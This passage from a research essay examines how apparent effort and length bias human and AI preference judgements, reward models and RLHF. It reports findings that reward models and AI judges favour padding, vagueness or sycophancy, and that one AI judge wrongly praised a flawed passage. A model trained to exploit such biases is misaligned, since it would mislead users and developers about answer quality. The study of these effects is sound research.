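$$\ln\frac{P(B \succ A)}{P(A \succ B)} = \Delta q + w_L\,\Delta L - w_R\,\Delta R$$

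The left side is the log-odds of choosing B, which equals B's lead in score in the Bradley–Terry model. On the right, $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality according to deliberative judgement, $\Delta L$ is how much more labour seems to have gone into B, and $\Delta R$ is how much more reading B takes. The weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ set how strongly evaluators respond to $\Delta L$ and $\Delta R$.

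Suppose the mistake about Russia puts B 0.4 behind on quality, its table and headings gain it 0.9, and its length costs it 0.3. The total is

$$-0.4 + 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.2$$

so B wins about 55% of the time. If evaluators had ignored effort, it would have won only 40%. But B would also win 55% of the time if it were better by 0.2 and nobody had any bias. Collecting more choices between the same two answers can't separate these cases, much as Xing proved for inattention.

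The equation has no term for checking effort because it works differently from the other two kinds. Evaluators who miss the mistake about Russia don't respond to the full −0.4, so a mistake that is hard to find shrinks the first term.

### When effort belongs in the judgement

The reading term may be a reasonable preference rather than a bias. The person tracing her family has to read the answer too, and a careful judge would count the two minutes she saves with the short one as part of its quality. But an evaluator's situation differs from a user's, because the evaluator reads both answers, to a question she didn't ask, with a queue of other pairs waiting. If 0.1 of the 0.3 penalty reflects reading time that users would also want to save, and the other 0.2 comes from the evaluator's queue, only the 0.2 is bias.

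For some texts, even the user's reading effort shouldn't count against them. *Parallelisms and deviations*, a study of poetic language, compared poems with proverbs and humorous couplets. The poems were the hardest to understand but got the highest aesthetic ratings, perhaps because working out a difficult line is part of the pleasure.

The labour term can also be reasonable, because someone who can't check an answer has to judge it by something else, and work often does improve a text. But a sensible guess can make a poor label. A teacher who marks history essays by their handwriting may rank the pupils roughly correctly, if the tidy ones also study harder. The marks would still contain no information about the pupils' knowledge of history beyond what the handwriting gave, and pupils would practise their handwriting to get better marks.

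Whether effort distorts a label therefore depends on what the label is for. Reading time is a fair consideration if the label records which answer people would rather receive, but both effort terms distort a label meant to record accuracy or depth.

### Changing the text or the story behind it

Researchers could adapt the method of Kruger and colleagues, who told people how long a work had taken to make. They would show everyone the same two answers, A and B, but tell half that A took longer to write and the other half that B did. If people chose B 60% of the time when told it took longer and 50% of the time when told A did, the stated times would have caused the difference, because the texts were the same.

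This would show that evaluators respond to effort when told about it, but not that they infer it from a table of century years. Some participants might also guess the purpose of the experiment and choose the answer they think is expected. If the stated times made no difference, evaluators might not have believed them, especially if they knew that a language model wrote both answers. A more believable version could vary how long the model had supposedly spent reasoning, though evaluators might reasonably expect longer reasoning to produce a better answer.

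Testing the effect of signs of labour in the text itself requires a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. A researcher might add a table and headings to the short calendar answer without adding any facts. If evaluators preferred the new version, they might be impressed by the work or might just find the table handy. Adding a sentence about the many archives the writer had consulted would be a cleaner test, because it suggests work without helping anyone use the answer.

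*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, used a similar design but varied tone instead of apparent labour. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

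| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. They had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably did little of this. They earned 60p per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on two answers and a list of possible errors.

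The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style. Crowdworkers' estimates fell short of theirs by 22 points for authoritative answers and 16 points for ordinary ones, and that 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. The shortfall for cautious answers was 5 points, and the gap between that and the other two is less likely to be chance. The researchers also knew what they expected to find when they checked the answers.

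The hidden instructions changed the length of answers and the rate of refusals as well as the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, but the researchers left refusals out of their main comparison. The change in real errors can't explain the crowdworkers' estimates, which moved the other way, but the change in length might have contributed to them.

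Complex language had no such effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones, which gives little support to the paper's hypothesis that complex language makes content seem true.

The paper is therefore early evidence that confident wording makes mistakes harder to notice for people who find checking laborious. It doesn't show that they admired the effort behind the confident answers, and nobody chose between two versions of the same answer. Separate groups rated overall quality and assertiveness from 1 to 5, and the two ratings were closely correlated (0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

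Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond these particular instructions. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that models can sound assertive even when their internal certainty is low. Its survey of 467 Americans tested whether an automatic measure of assertiveness matched people's impressions. Such a measure could help researchers confirm that two rewritten answers differ in tone as intended. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends earlier findings about English speakers to other languages, where phrases such as "I think" may express a different degree of doubt.

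Asking evaluators about accuracy alone may not avoid these problems. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different request, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their low opinion of the answers apparently affected how they judged the facts.

### Changing how people judge

Researchers could also keep the answers the same and vary the time allowed for judging them, giving some evaluators thirty seconds and others five minutes. If the long calendar answer did better among the hurried group, that might suggest that people rely more on signs of effort when they are short of time.

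The equation shows why this doesn't follow. If hurried evaluators notice only a quarter of the difference in quality, the total becomes −0.1 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the long answer wins 62% of the time instead of 55%, even though signs of labour count as much as before. Including some pairs of equal quality would help, because evaluators would have no quality difference to overlook. If hurried evaluators also chose the more laborious-looking answer more often in those pairs, the weight on labour had probably risen, or the weight on reading had fallen.

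Requiring everyone to finish both answers tests for a different problem. If the long answer's share fell from 55% to 45%, either the unread part contained something that counted against it or the extra reading annoyed people. If the share stayed the same, evaluators may have skipped only what didn't matter before, or they may now have scrolled to the end without taking it in. Making people read five hundred words could also create a new bias, since they may want to believe the effort was worthwhile. The listening experiment by Broukhim and colleagues had some of these problems and also changed the medium.

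The closest approach to deliberative judgement is to have people choose, check the facts, and then choose again. If the long answer's share dropped from 55% to 40%, many of the first choices had probably missed something. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* hints at this effect, as overall scores from people who had just looked for errors tracked those errors more closely than scores from people who hadn't. However, the researchers attributed this to priming, meaning that the list of errors may have changed what people thought they were supposed to care about, and a fact check could do the same.

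Some people will change their minds without checking anything, so the experiment needs a control group that chooses twice without checking. If 30% switch after checking and 20% switch in the control group, checking accounts for only about 10 percentage points. The first choice may also influence the second. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a face they rejected as the one they chose went on to favor it in later choices. Having one group check before choosing and another choose without checking would avoid this influence.

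A fact-check exposes the mistake about Russia, but evaluators can still admire the table. Stating how long each answer took to produce can reveal that admiration, though not the missed mistake. An experiment could vary both, with four groups that differ in whether they receive a fact-check and in which answer they believe took longer. If the stated times mattered only to people without a fact-check, evaluators would seem to be using effort as a substitute for knowledge. If the times mattered just as much after a fact-check, a lack of knowledge could no longer justify that preference for effort.

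### Trained writers and general readers

Two people can read the same texts carefully and still reach opposite verdicts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a trained writer and one by a language model, both imitating the same well-known author. They chose the better-written excerpt without knowing which one the model had produced.

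In one condition, the models worked from instructions and 20 samples of the author's prose. In the other, the researchers had further trained a model on the author's complete works.

| Readers | Chose the AI excerpt when the model had only instructions and samples | Chose the AI excerpt when the model had trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

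Chakrabarty and colleagues report the figures in the first column as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which make the preferences look stronger. Their ratio divides the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human one does, and with only two options this squares the ordinary odds. The two groups still disagree substantially, since trained writers strongly dislike the AI writing and general readers have a fairly modest preference for it.

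Expertise could explain this if the trained writers noticed flaws that the others missed. The trained writers agreed with each other far more (kappa 0.41) than the general readers did (0.08). Unlike the general readers, they also tended to reject excerpts that detection software rated as more typical of AI. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that tendency.

General readers may also have read less carefully. The researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need three or four minutes to read two 450-word excerpts. Everyone had to justify their choices in two or three sentences, which would have caught some of the people who weren't reading. But random choices would have brought the AI excerpts' share to 50%, not 57%, so something about them appealed to general readers. It may have been ease of reading, since the Czech readers studied by Milička and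 colleagues usually found AI passages easier.

Alternatively, general readers may have seen the clichés and not minded them. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such disagreements mostly reflect real differences in what readers value. They analysed judgements of 1,471 stories by 101 people and estimated how much each reader's preferences depended on 17 features of the text. One group, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes and emotions developed.

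These patterns don't rule out a difference in skill, because a reader who doesn't notice how a theme develops can't give it any weight. The data also came from five separate collections. Critics judged some and business students or MTurk workers judged others, so differences between the stories may explain part of the difference between readers.

A reader who can't explain her choice may still have a reasonable preference. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared models that predict human verdicts from stated criteria with models trained directly on the texts. In creative writing, humour and peer review, they estimate that people could put only 61% to 85% of the shared preference into words. Readers can evidently share a standard without being able to state it. Experts' selections were easier to capture in stated criteria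 than community votes were. This fits the higher agreement among trained writers, but it could reflect shared training as much as better judgement.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained writers also had unusual incentives. They earned $7.50 per comparison of writing quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. The trained writers had also written the human excerpts. Although nobody judged their own work, they may have favoured the kind of prose that writing programmes teach. That can't fully explain their choices, since they narrowly preferred the AI excerpts once the model had been trained on the author's books.

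To help separate skill from taste, researchers could point out the clichés to general readers and ask them to choose again. If many changed their minds, they had probably overlooked the clichés, but if they still liked the excerpt, their preference would look more like taste. However, pointing out clichés also teaches people that clichés are bad, so this test has the same weakness as checking for errors.

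General readers' taste may be what matters to a publisher who wants to know what people will buy. But the date Russia changed its calendar is a fact, so a group that knows it can better judge the long calendar answer.

### Choices without a preference behind them

A rater may also have no preference that effort could distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the responses used to train language models don't reflect a stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion (non-attitudes). They distinguish these answers from views formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind (constructed preferences) and from responses by people who misunderstand the task or don't read the text (measurement artefacts). Only the remaining responses, they argue, reflect genuine preferences,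 some of which are still unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw part of their evidence from PRISM, where some participants rated the same answer from the same model to the same message more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

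In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. For three pairs of requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in about one comparison in six. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

This evidence makes it hard to tell how common the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people give the same score twice. They also report that 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicates in PRISM had inconsistent scores, but in more than half of these the answers weren't identical. An appendix gives a rate of 55% from a much larger set of pairs. That set may include scores for rival answers to the same message, and preferring one answer to another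 isn't inconsistent.

PRISM showed rival answers together, so a participant might also reasonably score the greeting "Hi there!" lower next to a livelier reply. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by their own judgement, and only one researcher decided which PluriHarms requests were equivalent. Both datasets also contain ratings rather than choices between two texts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than answering an abstract question about one's preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also argue that inattention can't explain all the inconsistency, since it persisted among people who passed attention checks, but people can pass such checks without reading every answer carefully.

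Effort has more influence when an evaluator has no view about which answer is better. In the calendar example, the quality term in the equation is then zero, and the remaining terms come to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The long answer would win about 65% of the time, which would look to a developer like a clear preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, to find people whose answers are close to random. These repeats would also provide the baseline that an experiment with second judgements needs. But they wouldn't expose an evaluator who always picks whichever answer looks like it took more work, because she would make the same choice every time.

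## What a reward model learns from these judgements

A reward model could easily learn the pattern if evaluators always picked the answer that looks like more work, but most evaluators are less predictable. They study some pairs and skim others, and an impressive table may sway them only when they can't judge the content. A reward model has to fit all these choices with one score per text, and collecting more choices doesn't always correct a wrong score.

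### A model of limited attention

Xing describes an evaluator's choice between texts A and B with the equation

$$\ln\frac{P(B \succ A)}{P(A \succ B)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

The left side is again the log-odds of choosing B. On the right, $\Delta^*$ is how much better B is according to deliberative judgement. The attention multiplier $\beta$ is how strongly that difference affects the choice. The evaluator responds to the whole difference if $\beta$ is 1 and to a quarter of it if $\beta$ is 0.25. If $\beta$ is 0, her choice does not depend on quality. The default tendency $\eta$ is a tendency to choose one text regardless of its quality, for instance because of its format or its position on the screen.

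The equation takes its form from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it seems worth the effort. Xing considers an evaluator who benefits from picking the better text but incurs a cost for each unit of information she takes in. In this idealised case, the multiplier is one divided by the cost, so doubling the cost halves the effect of a difference in quality. For ordinary preference data, Xing assumes an equation of this form without deriving it.

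Effort bias fits into the equation, though Xing doesn't discuss it in these terms. Signs of labour, such as the table of century years, belong to the default, because they attract evaluators whatever the quality of the answer. A dislike of long texts also belongs there, with the opposite sign. The effort of reading and checking lowers the multiplier, because an evaluator who doesn't look up the Russian calendar can't respond to the mistake about it. This mapping is an interpretation, and the categories may overlap. For example, a table that impresses evaluators might also help them compare two answers, which would raise the multiplier.

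A developer can miss a bias in the default. Suppose evaluators pay equal attention to every pair, and signs of labour add the same amount to a text's appeal whatever text it is compared with. Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry model then fits the choices perfectly, with each text's score equal to its quality times the multiplier, plus its appeal. In the calendar example, the long answer is 0.4 behind on quality but gains 0.6 from the default, so it scores 0.2 higher. The reward model would also predict new choices by the same evaluators well, so testing it on those choices would not reveal the bias.

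### Close calls and hidden differences

With invented numbers, the equation gives the same near-even split when two texts are nearly equal, when their differences are hard to see, and when a default outweighs a real difference.

| Situation | Default | Multiplier | B's true lead | Log-odds | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts nearly equal | 0 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B much better, but the difference is hidden | 0 | 0.05 | +2 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
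| B much worse, but it looks like more work | 0.6 | 0.25 | −2 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

A reward model does little harm if it misorders two nearly equal texts. In the other two cases, the small lead it learns is badly wrong. Xing argues that hidden differences matter most for the safety of AI systems, since a fluent answer may be subtly misleading and a helpful-looking plan may carry long-term risks.

Xing proves that for any assumed text qualities and any multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Even without defaults, one can reproduce the choices by adjusting the multiplier for each pair, as long as the assumed qualities agree with the majority on each pair. So neither a larger reward model nor more choices of the same kind can recover deliberative judgement.

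If a developer somehow knew the default and the multiplier, more choices would help her estimate quality, but she might need a great many. When the multiplier is small, halving it means she needs about four times as many choices, because it halves the difference between the expected split and the split that the default alone would produce.

Suppose one text is better by one point, there is no default, and the developer wants at most a 5% risk of naming the wrong text. Xing's lower bound implies that the developer needs at least 4 choices if the multiplier is 1, 14 if it is 0.5 and 325 if it is 0.1. No number of choices is enough if it is 0. Extra votes on an evenly split pair provide very little information if the split comes from inattention, although developers sometimes regard such pairs as the most informative ones to collect more votes on.

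Response times might help separate these cases. Xing re-analysed an experiment in which 25 people decided, in 31,854 trials, which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, while the choices gave hardly any. The same difference also affected some people's choices about six times as strongly as others'.

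Texts would be harder to study this way. Anyone can see two bars at a glance, but an evaluator who chooses quickly between two texts may have found the answer obvious or may have stopped reading.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Multipliers that differ between pairs can produce a wrong ranking even without a default. In Xing's example, texts A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators easily see that B is better than C but have trouble comparing A with either. This could happen if B and C share a layout that makes their differences easy to spot, while A has a different layout.

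The log-odds of preferring A over B are $\varepsilon$, A over C $\varepsilon$, and B over C $5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. A majority therefore prefers the better text in every pair. But if each text had a single score and the log-odds were differences between scores, the log-odds for A over C would be the sum of the other two, $6\varepsilon$. They are only $\varepsilon$, so no three scores can reproduce all three log-odds.

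The Bradley–Terry model has to compromise. If we set C's score to 0, call the other two scores $a$ and $b$, and assume equally many comparisons of each pair, its solution for small $\varepsilon$ is approximately the one that minimises

$$(a-b-\varepsilon)^2 + (a-\varepsilon)^2 + (b-5\varepsilon)^2$$

At the minimum, $2a - b = 2\varepsilon$ and $2b - a = 4\varepsilon$, which gives

$$a = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon, \qquad b = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$$

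The model therefore ranks B above A, although A is better and most evaluators say so. B's easy win over C raises its score, while A gains little from a win that evaluators found hard to see. The order is still wrong when $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 and we solve for the scores exactly.

| Comparison | Evaluators' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
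| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The ranking also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collects. In the small-$\varepsilon$ approximation, A ranks first if the data contain more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of any other pair.

Xing chose the numbers to produce this reversal, and the largest multiplier is ten times the smallest. The example proves that a wrong ranking is possible, but not that it is common. Participants in PreferRead skipped more words in some responses than in others, so attention does vary, but nobody has measured the multipliers for real pairs of texts.

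### Looking for loops in Chatbot Arena

If multipliers vary between pairs, the leads usually won't add up, as with A, B and C. Xing looked for this in votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as an item with a single score. The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing left out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

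Xing divided the log-odds into a part that a single score per model can explain and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size and weighted by the number of votes. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, chance variation in the votes would make this share 2.5% on average, and at least 4.2% in fewer than 1% of cases (p = 0.008).

A single score per model doesn't fully explain these votes, but it comes close. Allowing for sampling noise, Xing estimates that the scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, compared with the one bit in an evenly split vote. The evidence that single scores are insufficient also became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

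Xing cautions that the test doesn't establish limited attention as the cause. Arena combines different people's votes on different questions, which can produce the same pattern. For example, if one model is good at code and another at poetry, the result of comparing them depends on which questions the voters asked.

Xing also compared types of question. The cyclic share was furthest above the level expected from noise for coding (8.1% against 4.5%), though this difference could be due to chance. For mathematics, it was not above that level. Coding answers may take more attention to evaluate, but an explanation based on attention fits poorly with the mathematics result, because an error in a mathematical argument can also take a lot of work to find.

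The test would miss the simplest form of effort bias. If every voter gave a fixed bonus to models whose answers looked like a lot of work, the leads would still be additive and the cyclic part would be zero.

### What trained reward models favour

Xing's equations show what scores can and can't recover from choices. Researchers can test which features raise a trained reward model's scores by having it score counterfactual pairs and comparing the scores with people's choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

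The researchers prepared 100 questions for each feature and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it with more of the feature, and then rewrite that version with less. They compared the two rewritten versions so that traces of rewriting wouldn't appear in only one of them. Three people judged each pair. For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions required knowledge of language technology. For the other features, they were Prolific participants, who could also declare a tie.

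The team then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preferences called Skywork.

| Feature increased | Majority of people preferred the version with more of it | Reward models preferred the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% of pairs | 60.1% of pairs |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The reward models usually preferred the longer version, while people usually preferred the shorter one. The models didn't favour jargon overall, but unlike people, they didn't penalise it. They preferred the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs, much more often than the researchers did. They chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and favoured sycophantic answers slightly less than people did.

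Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but this compares only the strength of the correlations, which have opposite signs.

The human percentages come from small samples and correspond to 30 of 89 pairs for length and 19 of 91 for jargon, excluding pairs without a clear majority. The 95% confidence interval for length is roughly 24% to 44%, so the gap between people and reward models is probably real. Judgements of individual pairs are less certain, because the published agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs.

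These results don't necessarily contradict PRISM and MultiPref, where people tended to choose longer responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else, which tends to produce padding, whereas longer responses in ordinary datasets often contain more information.

However, the rewriting changed more than length. In the paper's example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that adds details such as "at least 30 minutes daily" and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". People who rejected the longer version may have disliked its wording more than its length.

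The participants' preference for shorter answers may partly reflect effort bias. They earned $1 per pair however long they read, so longer answers took more time for no extra pay. They had to justify their choices, but nobody established what they would have chosen after careful checking. The comparison therefore shows that reward models differ from these participants, but only suggests how far they differ from careful judgement.

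### From a weak pattern to a firm preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to see where the reward models' preferences might come from. When only one answer used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They describe these as human choices, but Skywork combines several datasets, and AI models produced some of the labels.

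A reward model can turn even the small lead for jargon into a consistent preference. If jargon wins 54.4% of the time and nothing else distinguishes the answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

The reward model scores the answer with jargon only slightly higher, but it gives the same score every time, so it would rank that answer first in 100% of otherwise equal pairs, while people would choose it in only 54.4%. This can account for part of the gap between people and reward models, because Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which version scored higher and not by how much.

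That can't explain why a reward model prefers something people reject. For this, the feature usually has to accompany something they like. Suppose people choose a longer answer 70% of the time when it adds useful information and 40% of the time when it adds only padding, and three quarters of longer answers add information. Longer answers then win

$$0.75 \times 70\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 62.5\%$$

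of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish information from padding will learn to score every longer answer about 0.5 higher. When it meets a padded answer, it will prefer it, although 60% of people would not. These people may have judged every answer carefully, so a reward model can acquire a length bias from evaluators who had none.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed jargon more in the counterfactual pairs, where it was the main difference, than in ordinary answers, where it appears together with many other features. They also found patterns in the training data that a reward model could learn, but a correlation can't show that those patterns caused the model's preferences. They tried to correct the models by training them further on counterfactual pairs, but this doesn't show where the preferences first came from.

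Some of a reward model's biases may come from the text its underlying language model learned from before it became a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom.

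Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using the same preferences and settings for both. With 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the difference between the two models shrank early in training but never disappeared. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove the difference. That many pairs weren't enough when they compared either model with a third, Qwen.

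The results make it plausible that a reward model's preferences come partly from text that no evaluator judged. However, this study did not test length or jargon, and a preference for single words may not resemble a preference for long answers. The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were also built on Gemma and Llama. To separate the influence of the unjudged text from that of human judgements, researchers could train reward models from different language models on preferences in which long and short answers win equally often, then test them on the counterfactual pairs.

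### AI judges and length

Developers also ask language models to compare texts directly. These AI judges also tend to prefer longer texts, even though boredom and flat fees per pair don't affect them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports on four AI judges that compared summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average.

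The researchers then had the models revise each summary until it was about a tenth as long as its article. The longer summary still won 57% of decided pairs, although the average gap was only about one word. A single word is very unlikely to have mattered to the judges, so the longer summaries probably tended to have something else the judges preferred. The drop from 74% to 57% suggests that length, or the extra content it allowed, mattered in the original comparisons. But the revision could also have changed what the summaries contained, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

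Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgements, so their figures don't show whether people would have been less influenced. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of AI systems that hold spoken conversations, tested both and reports a length bias of +17.3% for AI judges and +12.9% for people. Since AI judges don't tire, fatigue can't be the only possible cause of a length bias, though fatigue or skipping may still partly explain the bias in people.

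AI judges may have learned to favour length from human preferences, or from AI labels based on those preferences. If so, their verdicts do not independently confirm that longer texts are better. They may also have learned it from ordinary writing, in which careful answers are often longer.

A preference for information could have the same effect. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied AI judges of answers about images and found that they favour more informative answers even when these are wrong. On one benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs from 32% to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. Such a judge would favour the long calendar answer for its extra facts, including the false one about Russia.

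The preference for longer texts also varies by task. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three AI models designed to return choices and probabilities without written reasoning. For one of them, Jev, an extra standard deviation of length went with a rise of 10.9 percentage points in the probability that it would choose a text as funnier. When Jev judged helpfulness, the rise was only 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. These are correlations, but they are evidence against a general preference for long texts in AI judges.

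AI judges can also have trouble detecting some differences. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

In Xing's terms, position is a default that decides the choice when the multiplier is low. The researchers likewise suggest that judges fall back on position when they struggle to tell the summaries apart. They then let the judges declare a tie and write an analysis of each summary before deciding. Swapping the order still changed a median of 42.7% of verdicts on which summary was more informative, but only 4.0% of those on fluency. Judging informativeness requires working out which facts each summary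 keeps, so a task that takes a person more effort can also be harder for a machine.

### Authorship labels and AI judges

AI judges also respond strongly to claims about who wrote a text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) paired 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in 99 styles, with versions by GPT-4. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. Some saw correct author labels, some saw the labels swapped, and others saw none.

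| Labels | People chose the GPT-4 passage | AI judges chose the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

When Haverals and Martin swapped the labels, people's choices changed by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' by 34.3. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, a label had no reliable effect on how people rated a single story. People may respond more to authorship when they see two labels side by side, as they may have with the two paintings and their stated production times. But Haverals and Martin's labels also named Queneau, a celebrated writer whose reputation could account for some of the human effect. They retested only the AI judges with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the results were similar.

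Nobody asked the judges how much work they thought each passage had taken, so this doesn't directly measure the effort heuristic. But in one exercise, AI judges seem to have relied on the authorship label instead of making an easy check. The passage had to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. AI judges chose this faulty version in 11 of 38 runs when it was labelled as AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. One praised it for successfully avoiding the letter. Human judges chose it less often when it was labelled as human-written (6 of 33) than when it was labelled as AI-written (12 of 31).

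Agrawal and Mamidi found that the effect of labelling texts "human" or "AI" depends heavily on the judge and the task. Swapping the labels on two summaries changed one model's probability of choosing a given summary by 32 percentage points, but another's by only 7. When models judged the helpfulness of responses, the effect ranged from about zero to 4 points.

Haverals and Martin suggest that AI models acquired a bias against machine-made art during training, partly through human preferences. But a model can learn little about preferring human authorship from people's choices between two unlabelled chatbot answers. The bias could also have come from what people write about AI. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same pairs of texts, labelled as human or AI, before and after its preference training. If the labels affected its choices as much before as after, the bias probably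 came from the text it was trained on earlier.

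## How preference optimisation can enlarge the bias

A reward model that slightly overrates long answers does users no harm until developers train a language model to score well on it. The language model can then write long answers more often and make them longer, so a small scoring advantage can end up making almost every answer long.

### How a small lead grows

RLHF looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

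$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score $r(y)$ of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for departing from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers. The weight $\lambda$, which many papers write as $\beta$, sets the penalty's strength.

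The best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. For two answers A and B, this means

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} \times e^{(r_B - r_A)/\lambda}$$

In the calendar example, 55 of 100 evaluators chose the long answer although it was worse, which gave it a lead of 0.2. Suppose the starting model writes only these two answers, each half the time.

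| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | How often the trained model writes the long answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model writes the long answer as often as evaluators chose it. Researchers often use much smaller weights, but the effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores, which some teams adjust. This enlargement isn't specific to effort, since a lead that the answer deserved would grow in the same way.

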